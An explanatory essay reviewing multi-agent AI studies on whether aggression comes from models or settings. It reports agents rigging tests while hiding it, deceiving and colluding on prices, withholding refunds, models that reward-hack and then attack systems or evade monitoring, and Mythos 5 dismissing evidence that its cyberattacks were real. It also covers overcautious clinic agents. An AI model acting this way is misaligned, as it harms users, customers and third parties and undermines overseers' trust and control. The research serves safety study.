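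A truce between agents can also leave users without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions against each other and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and wrote in its notes that it should avoid being caught doing so. The agents whose versions lost conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents had replaced sabotage with a rule, much as the agents in *CoopEval* did with contracts, but no user had approved the rule.

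The researchers built the conflict into the tasks and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. Anthropic says the design was inspired by a behaviour it had seen in real use, so the situation has some basis in practice. But because every run had these features, the experiment can't show how much sabotage would remain if the tasks were compatible, if the agents lacked those privileges, or if their instructions mentioned other people's work. It supports the view that aggression is the default only for agents with conflicting goals and the means to act on them. How the runs ended is better evidence about the models, since the setting was the same for all of them.

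Each run also used three copies of a single model, and all the models in the study were Anthropic's. Copies tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. Because a truce requires everyone to agree, copies may reach one more easily than a mixed group would.

### Different models in the same setting

Most people who share equipment don't have completely incompatible goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a milder conflict using models from several companies. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared one overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that language models process. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Each agent had information about how important its own user's jobs were, could message the other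 agents, and could stop or shrink anyone's job.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 never did. All the models faced the same budget, tools and scarcity, so scarcity alone can't explain the difference. Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that aggression depends on the agent itself.

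The interference may have helped the group. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, presumably because stopping a minor job frees tokens for an important one. Tagging had a similar benefit in the commons game, where it kept agents from exhausting the apples. Opus 5 teams left everyone's jobs alone but achieved only 30 per cent of the best plan's value, compared with 64 per cent when a single Opus 5 agent handled all the users' requests. However, Paliskara and colleagues used another language model to classify which interventions had consent, and didn't check its classifications against human judgements.

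Models also differ in a commercial setting. The company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents manage competing vending machines for a simulated year. Its report *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceived others and sought power over them to make more money. The company found no such conduct by Opus 4.8, although that model still joined price cartels, less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the tactics returned with the next model, Fable 5. One Fable 5 agent planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

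Training is a likely cause of these changes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the misconduct to training for business and for resisting hostile agents, and that the misconduct disappeared when the company left this training out of Opus 4.8.

An agent in the arena can ignore customers' requests for refunds and keep the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded $8.54 over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. One Opus 5 agent reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring the requests. The rules therefore allowed misconduct and did little to penalize it, but a model could win without it. These reports warrant some caution because Andon Labs both runs the arena and chooses which incidents to describe, and most of the incidents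 involve dishonesty rather than attacks.

A single unusual agent can affect everyone else's results. *Social Priors* (2026) tests this with a fishing game introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing more. Each agent is told to maximise its own long-term income. When *Social Priors* replaced one of the five with an agent trained to be prosocial or antisocial, the whole group's results changed, even though the lake and the instruction stayed the same.

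### The same models in different settings

In a second test by Paliskara and colleagues, each user in a group of 4 to 16 sent an agent to help arrange something for the group, such as a food order with a spending limit or a place to stay. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Opus 5 agents made at least one change that went against this request in 72 per cent of team episodes, although the model had earlier appeared to leave other agents' work alone. The figures for the other three models were similar, at 74 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 65 and 77 per cent for two GPT models.

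Requests failed partly because agents placed the order before reading their messages. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed episodes, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read the message before ordering only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes in which the request had failed. Opus 5 teams honoured it in 45.5 per cent of unchanged reruns, and in 73.1 per cent when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 30.3 and 62.3 per cent.

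This supports the environmental explanation, though many of the agents may not have known about the request. Overriding a request does harm another user's interests, but it isn't much like shutting down a rival's program. A model's behavior in one setting also isn't enough to call it considerate. Opus 5 had the best record of the tested models with the shared budget but an ordinary one with the shared orders.

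Competing agents can collude instead of attacking each other. Anthropic had three to eight agents, each tasked with maximising its own profit, sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. In the standard model of this game, called Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so rivals undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

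The sellers colluded and so avoided a price war that would have hurt them all, but customers paid higher prices. The pricing game is therefore evidence against the claim that competition between capable agents leads to aggression by default. It also shows that peace among agents can harm others. The sellers could all gain from higher prices, whereas the three agents in the rewriting task couldn't all finish their jobs.

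In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to thirty a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent's requests crowded out the others' without any agent having to target another, just as overeating in Harvest leaves less for others.

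In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of scarcity in records from Vending-Bench Arena. They had a language model classify 2,583 emails that agents sent each other over 20 simulated years of business. It labelled 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. False claims made up about two thirds of these.

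Emails were more often misaligned when the sender was low on stock, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If an email would otherwise have a 12 per cent chance of being misaligned, that ratio raises it to about 18 per cent. When two other models judged the emails, the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and the margin of error for both included no effect. Falling revenue made no detectable difference. The most reliable predictor of a misaligned email was whether the sender had recently received one from the same recipient (odds ratio 1.65).

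This modestly supports the idea that scarcity makes agents behave worse. Nobody varied the stock experimentally, so something else could cause both the shortage and the emails. Many of the false claims may also be mistakes. In the 131 false claims where the researchers could read a summary of the agent's reasoning, their main judge found no stated intention to deceive. An agent with empty shelves may lie to get supplies, or it may be too busy to check its facts. One of the four authors works for Andon Labs.

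Li and colleagues found that the share of misaligned emails varied more between models than between stock levels, ranging from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent of a model's emails. Models that made more profit when running a business alone were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails, and they didn't single out weaker opponents.

Agents can also do more harm in a team than alone, even when they aren't competing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between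 patient safety and lower costs.

With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on this task was a poor guide to its gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points.

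Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients, or fix it once they had noticed. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across all five models from 24 points to 4. Naming one agent as safety lead and writing down the safety requirements largely closed the gap.

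The same model made safer choices alone than in a team. The study isn't about aggression, since none of these agents attacked a colleague, but it matters to the dispute because it separates the effect of a model's training from the effect of how people organise its copies. Training each agent to care about harm is not enough if none of them takes responsibility for the overall result.

### When the wording changes

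A language model learns a game's rules mostly by reading them, so changing a few words in the instructions can affect its behaviour as much as changing the rules. Masumori and Ikegami observed this effect in models that are now old (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, 2025). Their agents lived on a grid, used energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could collect food, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described the rules and these actions but set no goal, not even to survive.

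In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent would have let an agent survive at most about 20 more steps. In another version of the test, the researchers told the agents, in one extra sentence, that they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, original wording (%) | Attacked, "game" wording (%) | Shared energy, original wording (%) |
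|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

GPT-4.1 and two smaller GPT models also never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and their averages and standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials exactly. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials with the original wording and in one of six with the game wording. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The contrast between GPT-4o and the two Claude models, which never attacked in twelve trials, is much harder to explain by chance.

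Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. They argue that GPT-4o's restraint in the game version suggests its attacks were more than strategic play. But the result fits at least as well with the model continuing a familiar kind of story. The original instructions describe creatures that die without energy and can "attack and kill" each other for it, and a model trained to continue text may supply what usually happens next in such a story. Calling the scenario a game gives the model a different story to continue. Masumori and Ikegami did, however, try milder words for attacking and saw similar behaviour. Under either explanation, no instruction or score rewarded the attacks, so they must have come from what the models learned earlier combined with the situation the instructions described.

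The results don't support the researchers' other claim, that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1, which they count among the larger models, never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original wording.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested wording that raised the stakes in *The Hunger Game Debate*. Four leading models of the time discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told them that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". A language model then scored each contribution for flattery, alarmist language, boasting and insults, and the researchers combined these scores into a measure of over-competition.

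| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a factual answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Proposing research | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Writing a persuasive essay | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat raised the score more than fourfold on the two open-ended tasks, and the essays' factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. A judge who commented on the quality of the answers after each round reduced over-competition on all three tasks, but the share of correct factual answers dropped from 20 to 10 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 produced the most boasting, and Claude Opus 4 produced the most alarmist language.

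"Aggression" in this study means belittling an opponent, which is much milder than disabling one. Within that limit, the study supports Oesterheld's argument that prizes for rank give players a reason to hurt their rivals. The two versions used the same models and tasks and differed only in the announced prize. Whether that is a change of wording or of environment is partly a matter of definition, because a prize that exists only in the instructions is part of both.

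The description an agent is given can also differ from the real rules. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Claude agents drew from a stock that their instructions presented as a shared resource at risk. In fact, the program filled every request up to the available stock, the stock never collapsed, and no agent's withdrawals affected the others. The only real danger for an agent was its own insolvency. The agents held back together to protect the stock and let themselves go insolvent. They acted on the description, whereas a learning agent like those in Gathering would have adjusted to the payoffs it actually got.

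Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a resource that really was scarce. It also means that when language models attack or cooperate more under scarcity in other experiments, the cause could be the scarcity itself or just the mention of it.

Instructions can also make agents too reluctant to take something from others. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a clinic with a full calendar, where an urgent patient could get a same-day appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. When Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they often booked a later day instead. With firmer instructions, which included a rule against offering any alternative to a same-day visit, the agents booked the urgent patient in time and found the displaced patient a new appointment in 95.3 per cent of cases, up from 70.5. An agent that avoids imposing even a small loss, such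 as a moved routine appointment, can leave another patient much worse off.

### Changing the model and the setting together

To show how much the model and the setting each matter, an experiment has to vary both. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) did this in *Survival at Any Cost?*, testing 11 models, all now superseded, at three levels of scarcity. In each run, four copies of a model had to keep themselves powered for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid that gave them more energy. The researchers told the agents that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it directly harmed humans and was forbidden.

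With low resources, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. At the other two resource levels, they began with enough power to last the whole run. Some models used the grid many times anyway. Out of a possible 52 times per run, Qwen 2.5 72B used it 19.7 times when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B, the count rose from 18 to 21. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid at any resource level.

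When Mohammadi and Yavari compared pairs of models at the same level of scarcity, about 84 per cent of the pairs differed significantly. Only 5 of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly as power became scarcer, and one of those five hardly ever used the grid. The choice of model mattered more than scarcity in this experiment, but that ranking depends on which models and power levels were sampled, as with Lewontin's genes and environments. The 11 models had very different training, while the three power levels covered a fairly narrow range. The victims were also people outside the simulation rather than rival agents.

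The table groups the main experiments by what the researchers changed or, for the vending emails, by what differed between the records they compared.

| Experiment | What differed | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible rewriting tasks | Model | Aggression as default in how the conflict began, changing the agent in how it ended |
| Shared token budget | Model | Changing the agent |
| Shared orders | Setting: whether agents must read messages | Changing the environment |
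| Price setting | Setting: whether sellers can talk | None directly, but it counts against aggression as default |
| Vending emails | Setting: stock levels | Changing the environment, weakly |
| Sepsis program | Setting: one agent or nine | Changing the environment |
| Two agents without food | Model and wording | Changing the agent |
| Debate with removal | Wording of the prize | Changing the environment |
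| Forbidden power grid | Model and setting | Changing the agent first, then the environment |

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to change the agents without changing the power supply. Their system is a crude version of Loukides's "guilt module". A number goes up each time an agent taps the grid. Once the number passes a threshold, the software adds a sentence to the agent's next instructions saying that the agent feels guilty and has an impulse to make amends. A second number tracks satisfaction in the same way, going up when the agent helps others.

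Researchers tested the guilt system on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen, two of the models that had used the grid most. When power was scarce, Gemini's use of the grid fell from 69 to 15 per cent of the turns its agents were alive, and Qwen's fell from 60 to 13 per cent. Some agents apologised and transferred power to others, which had almost never happened before. Putting the moral and emotional guidance in the original instructions instead worked much less well for Qwen, which still tapped the grid 20.8 times per run, compared with 6.9 times with the guilt system. Some Qwen agents planned to use the grid first and atone afterwards. For Gemini, the two methods worked about equally well under scarcity, at 8.5 and 8.2 times per run, and putting the guidance in the instructions worked better when power was plentiful.

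Like a harm penalty, the guilt system responds to each offence after it happens. But it works only by adding a sentence to the text the agent reads, and it does not change the model's weights. If the software stops adding the sentence, the agent returns to its earlier behaviour.

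## Whether a harm penalty learned in training holds in new settings

Unlike Mohammadi and Yavari's guilt system, a harm penalty in training changes the agent's weights, so it can still affect the agent's behavior after the penalty is removed. This matters because developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, and after that the model no longer receives a score for its actions. Whether it still avoids harm then depends on what it learned from the penalty.

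### What a penalty can teach

In the invented apple field, a tag was worth 5 apples, so a penalty of 6 made it a loss. An agent trained with that penalty stops tagging, but its behavior in the training field can't show whether it has learned to avoid harm everywhere or something narrower. It may have learned only not to fire the beam, and would still shut its rival behind a gate if a new map had one. It may have learned to avoid losing points, and would tag again wherever it expected no penalty. Or it may have learned to avoid harm only where harm seems to matter, and would attack in a setting that it took for an exercise.

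For an agent that only wants to keep its points, the decision depends on how likely it thinks the penalty is. If it expects a tag to bring the penalty with probability q, the attack is worth

5 − 6q

apples, so it attacks whenever q is below five sixths. A penalty of 50 lowers that threshold to one tenth. But no penalty, however large, deters an agent that is sure nobody is keeping score.

Researchers call the general problem goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designer didn't intend. The standard early example comes from Langosco and colleagues. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

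The reward was sound, but the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so an agent could earn the same reward by learning to go right as by learning to get the coin. The obvious remedy is to change the environment by moving the coin around. A harm penalty has the same problem if every harm in training involves the same beam, because an agent could escape the penalty by learning to avoid the beam rather than harm in general.

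### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Some evidence suggests that a penalty can carry over to new settings. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Google's small language model Gemma 2 to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1). The instructions included each player's move from the previous round, but the moves were labelled "action1" and "action2" and the game was not named.

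Different copies of the model received different rewards. One was rewarded with its own points. Another lost 3 points whenever it defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and otherwise got nothing. A third got the sum of both players' points. A fourth got its own points minus the same 3-point penalty, which was three times the 1 point it could gain by defecting.

Against a tit-for-tat opponent, the selfish copy learned to defect. The copy with only the penalty and the copy that combined the penalty with its own points both avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100 per cent of the time. However, the combined copy cooperated and defected about equally often over five training runs.

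Tennant and colleagues then had the models play four other games, with new payoffs and new labels for the moves ("action3" and "action4"), against an opponent that moved at random. The models received no further training and no penalty. In all four games, the copy trained on the penalty alone still almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated. It usually defected after the opponent had defected, which its norm allowed but a penalty on all harm would have discouraged.

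The copy trained on the sum of both players' points transferred less well. It cooperated nearly all the time, whatever the game. In one of the new games, the players get 4 points each if both defect, 1 each if both cooperate, and nothing if their moves differ. Against a random opponent, always cooperating earns the pair an average of 1 point a round, and always defecting earns them 4. The copy had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both goals lead to the same behaviour, as did reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level.

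In other tests, the models' choices depended on the form of the prompt. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish copy looked very moral and the morally trained copies looked worse, because all of them kept choosing the labels they had learned. When the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, without any payoffs, the choices were closer to random but still leaned the way each copy had been trained. The models may also have guessed from the numbering that "action3" corresponded to "action1", which would make the switch to new labels a weaker test than it seems.

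*MoralReason* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, similarly argues that the test games were too much like the training game to prove that the moral framework generalised, and that the method trains a model's choices but ignores the reasoning behind them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used worked examples instead of rewards to give GPT-4o either selfish or moral preferences. A fairly small set of examples changed its behaviour substantially, but both versions sometimes made choices that didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

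Tennant and colleagues also trained some copies on selfish rewards for 500 episodes and then on moral rewards for another 500. In later tests, these copies played much like those trained only on moral rewards. This suggests that retraining can correct a selfish agent, but it probably works in reverse too. An owner who keeps training a well-behaved agent for profit alone may remove the restraint that the penalty produced, though the experiment didn't test that order.

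### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what such commercial training does. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the small models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the small models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

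This training did not reward claims for being false, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. The table shows the results of the second method. "False claims" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version (%) | False claims before training (%) | False claims after training (%) |
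|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Some form of misconduct increased in nine of their ten comparisons. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

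The paper's headline figures look larger than those in the table because they are relative changes. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Two of the headline claims also combine results from different training runs. The paper pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7 per cent more deceptive. The election claim pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

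The name "Moloch's Bargain" implies that the models gained sales or votes by giving up honesty. Most of the results fit that description, but Qwen's pitches became more misleading while selling hardly any better. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, so this case is weak evidence either way. Persuasiveness carried over from the simulated audience to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

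These models harmed their audience and not each other, so this isn't the kind of aggression seen in Gathering. But both had safety training from their developers and instructions to be truthful, and a modest amount of training for approval still made them less honest in most cases. A harm penalty learned earlier in training could weaken in the same way.

### Cheating that spreads

The models in *Moloch's Bargain* misbehaved in the task they were trained on. Bad conduct learned in one task might also spread to unrelated ones, which would be more worrying. Much of this concern is about reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model that can't fix a program may make it quit early so that a badly designed test records a pass.

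In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in this way also began to misbehave in other situations. They reduced this wider misbehavior by telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so it may be less likely to learn to disregard what its developers want.

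Even with inoculation, the models in the Anthropic study still cheated after training and showed some wider misconduct, according to *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The result also suggests a risk for harm penalties. If the penalty misses some attacks, training will still reward them, and the agent may learn that doing what its designers forbid earns reward. Nobody has tested this for attacks on other agents.

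How reliably cheating leads to wider misconduct is also in dispute. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. Their models learned to cheat consistently, but wider misconduct appeared in only some models and some runs.

In Anthropic's later study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It did these things to succeed at the task at hand, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current episode.

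A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on such code alone makes a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. With the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when flawed code made up 90 per cent of the examples. But when the researchers asked for answers written as a Python string, a model trained with only a fifth of the examples flawed gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

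Training the model on helpful conversations afterwards didn't reliably help, and some models still misbehaved in response to the coding format after 10,000 examples. Inoculation had a similar weakness, because instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misconduct back even when they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues found that this happened less, but still happened, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how large developers work.

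A harm penalty could plausibly make an agent peaceful only in prompts that resemble the ones in which it was penalised. For example, gathering agents trained with a penalty in an apple field might pass every test there but still harm others in a warehouse.

### When a real setting looks like an exercise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so harm that would have been simulated was real.

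Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they thought everything was simulated, but on closer study it concluded that some of them had discounted strong evidence that it was real. In the most serious case, involving Mythos 5, researchers went back to points in the record and edited it to make clearer that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to judge the surroundings real, so the model's conclusion apparently depended on what would let it continue.

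Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Training may have contributed, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was fake. This became less common as training went on, and Anthropic did not find a single cause.

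Anthropic reduced the severity of biased reasoning by using training environments in which the task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. On Anthropic's severity scale from 1 to 10, a checkpoint from halfway through Mythos 5's training averaged about 5.2. Further training with more of these environments lowered the average to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

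Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 did so at least once in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly decided that some part of the situation was fake, so the figures can't show what the same models would do if they believed everything was real.

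An agent that attacks only in simulations does no harm as long as it can tell them from reality. GPT-4o seemed to show a mild version of the opposite habit, holding back when Masumori and Ikegami called the setting a game. Either habit makes an agent's behaviour depend on a label that may be wrong. Penalising harm in simulations is still worthwhile, but the agent must also learn not to treat an uncertain setting as a simulation just because that would be convenient.

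### Agents that seek whatever gets them selected

Some researchers expect training to produce agents that care mainly about passing it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the idea that training strengthens a pattern in an AI to the extent that the pattern's behaviour gets it selected. If one pattern avoids harm, another avoids being marked down, and the penalty catches every attack, both patterns behave identically and training does not favour the first. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

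Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls agents of the second sort fitness-seekers. They aim at whatever gets their behaviour selected, which could be reward in the current episode, the reinforcement of a particular action, or being chosen for release. "Fitness" here means success in this selection, not the score that Singh and colleagues used to judge whole lifetimes.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, such agents try to do well only in ways that somebody can check. A harm penalty would therefore remove only the attacks that the designer can detect. Even without spite, an agent would have reason to attack a rival if the rival's loss helped it under the selection rule and nobody was likely to notice.

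A fitness-seeker may still be easier to manage than an agent with its own long-term plans. It has little reason to protect other agents, and would report a colleague's misconduct if that earned a reward. It may also respond quickly to a new penalty, perhaps just from reading about it, if developers have described its rewards honestly in the past. But the same responsiveness could let an outsider turn it against its owner by offering a better reward. Redwood Research also warns that the agent's motives might change during long use, and that a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might take control of its reward by force. The group calls its analysis speculative, and taking control by force would require systems far more capable than those in the experiments above.

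On this argument, developers should remove opportunities to cheat from training environments, since each one rewards the agent for working out what the scoring misses. Redwood Research's "spillway" proposal is a fallback for when some cheating remains. Developers would teach the model to want a high score, but only on the current task. After release, they would promise it full marks whatever it did, so that its better motives would guide its choices instead. The proposal was published without experimental results, and its supporters acknowledge that the desire for a high score might crowd out the better motives.

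### What a decisive test would require

To find out whether an agent avoids harm or only avoids losing points, researchers have to change what it expects the score to reward. Simply telling it is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that the grader preferred one style of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the two. The measure of reward-seeking is

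gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

where the style is the one that the first copy's grader prefers. If the first copy uses it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored the grader and followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, and the same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. As a check, the researchers measured a model that Redwood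 Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

The same method could test whether a harm penalty holds in new settings. Researchers would train an agent with the penalty in a field where apples are scarce, then change one feature at a time and keep everything else the same. The table shows what each kind of agent should do.

| What the agent learned | A new way to harm the rival | It believes that harm is not scored | It believes that the setting is an exercise |
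|---|---|---|---|
| Not to use the beam | Attacks | No attack | No attack |
| To avoid losing points | No attack | Attacks | No attack |
| To avoid harm only where it seems to count | No attack | No attack | Attacks |
| To avoid harm | No attack | No attack | No attack |

Attacking has to increase the agent's reward in every condition, leaving the penalty aside, so a second agent trained without the penalty should attack in all three. If it doesn't, the first agent's restraint can't be attributed to the penalty. The new way of doing harm also has to be a different action, such as shutting a gate or emptying the rival's store.

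The runs should be long, because a test of single moves could miss an agent that attacks only after everything else has failed. The incidents that Anthropic assessed each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Some agents should also continue training with reward only for apples, to see how long they avoid harm without the penalty.

Existing studies each cover part of this design. Tennant and colleagues changed the payoffs and the labels. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about scoring but looked at honesty and coding style. Anthropic changed the evidence that a setting was real. None combined all three changes in a setting where agents could gain by attacking each other.

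A designer could also use the result to decide what to change. If an agent attacks by a new method, its training needs to cover a wider range of harms. If it attacks when it expects not to be scored, a larger penalty won't help. Until somebody finds a way to change such an agent's goals, it is safer to make sure that the agent gains nothing by attacking in the setting where it will be used.
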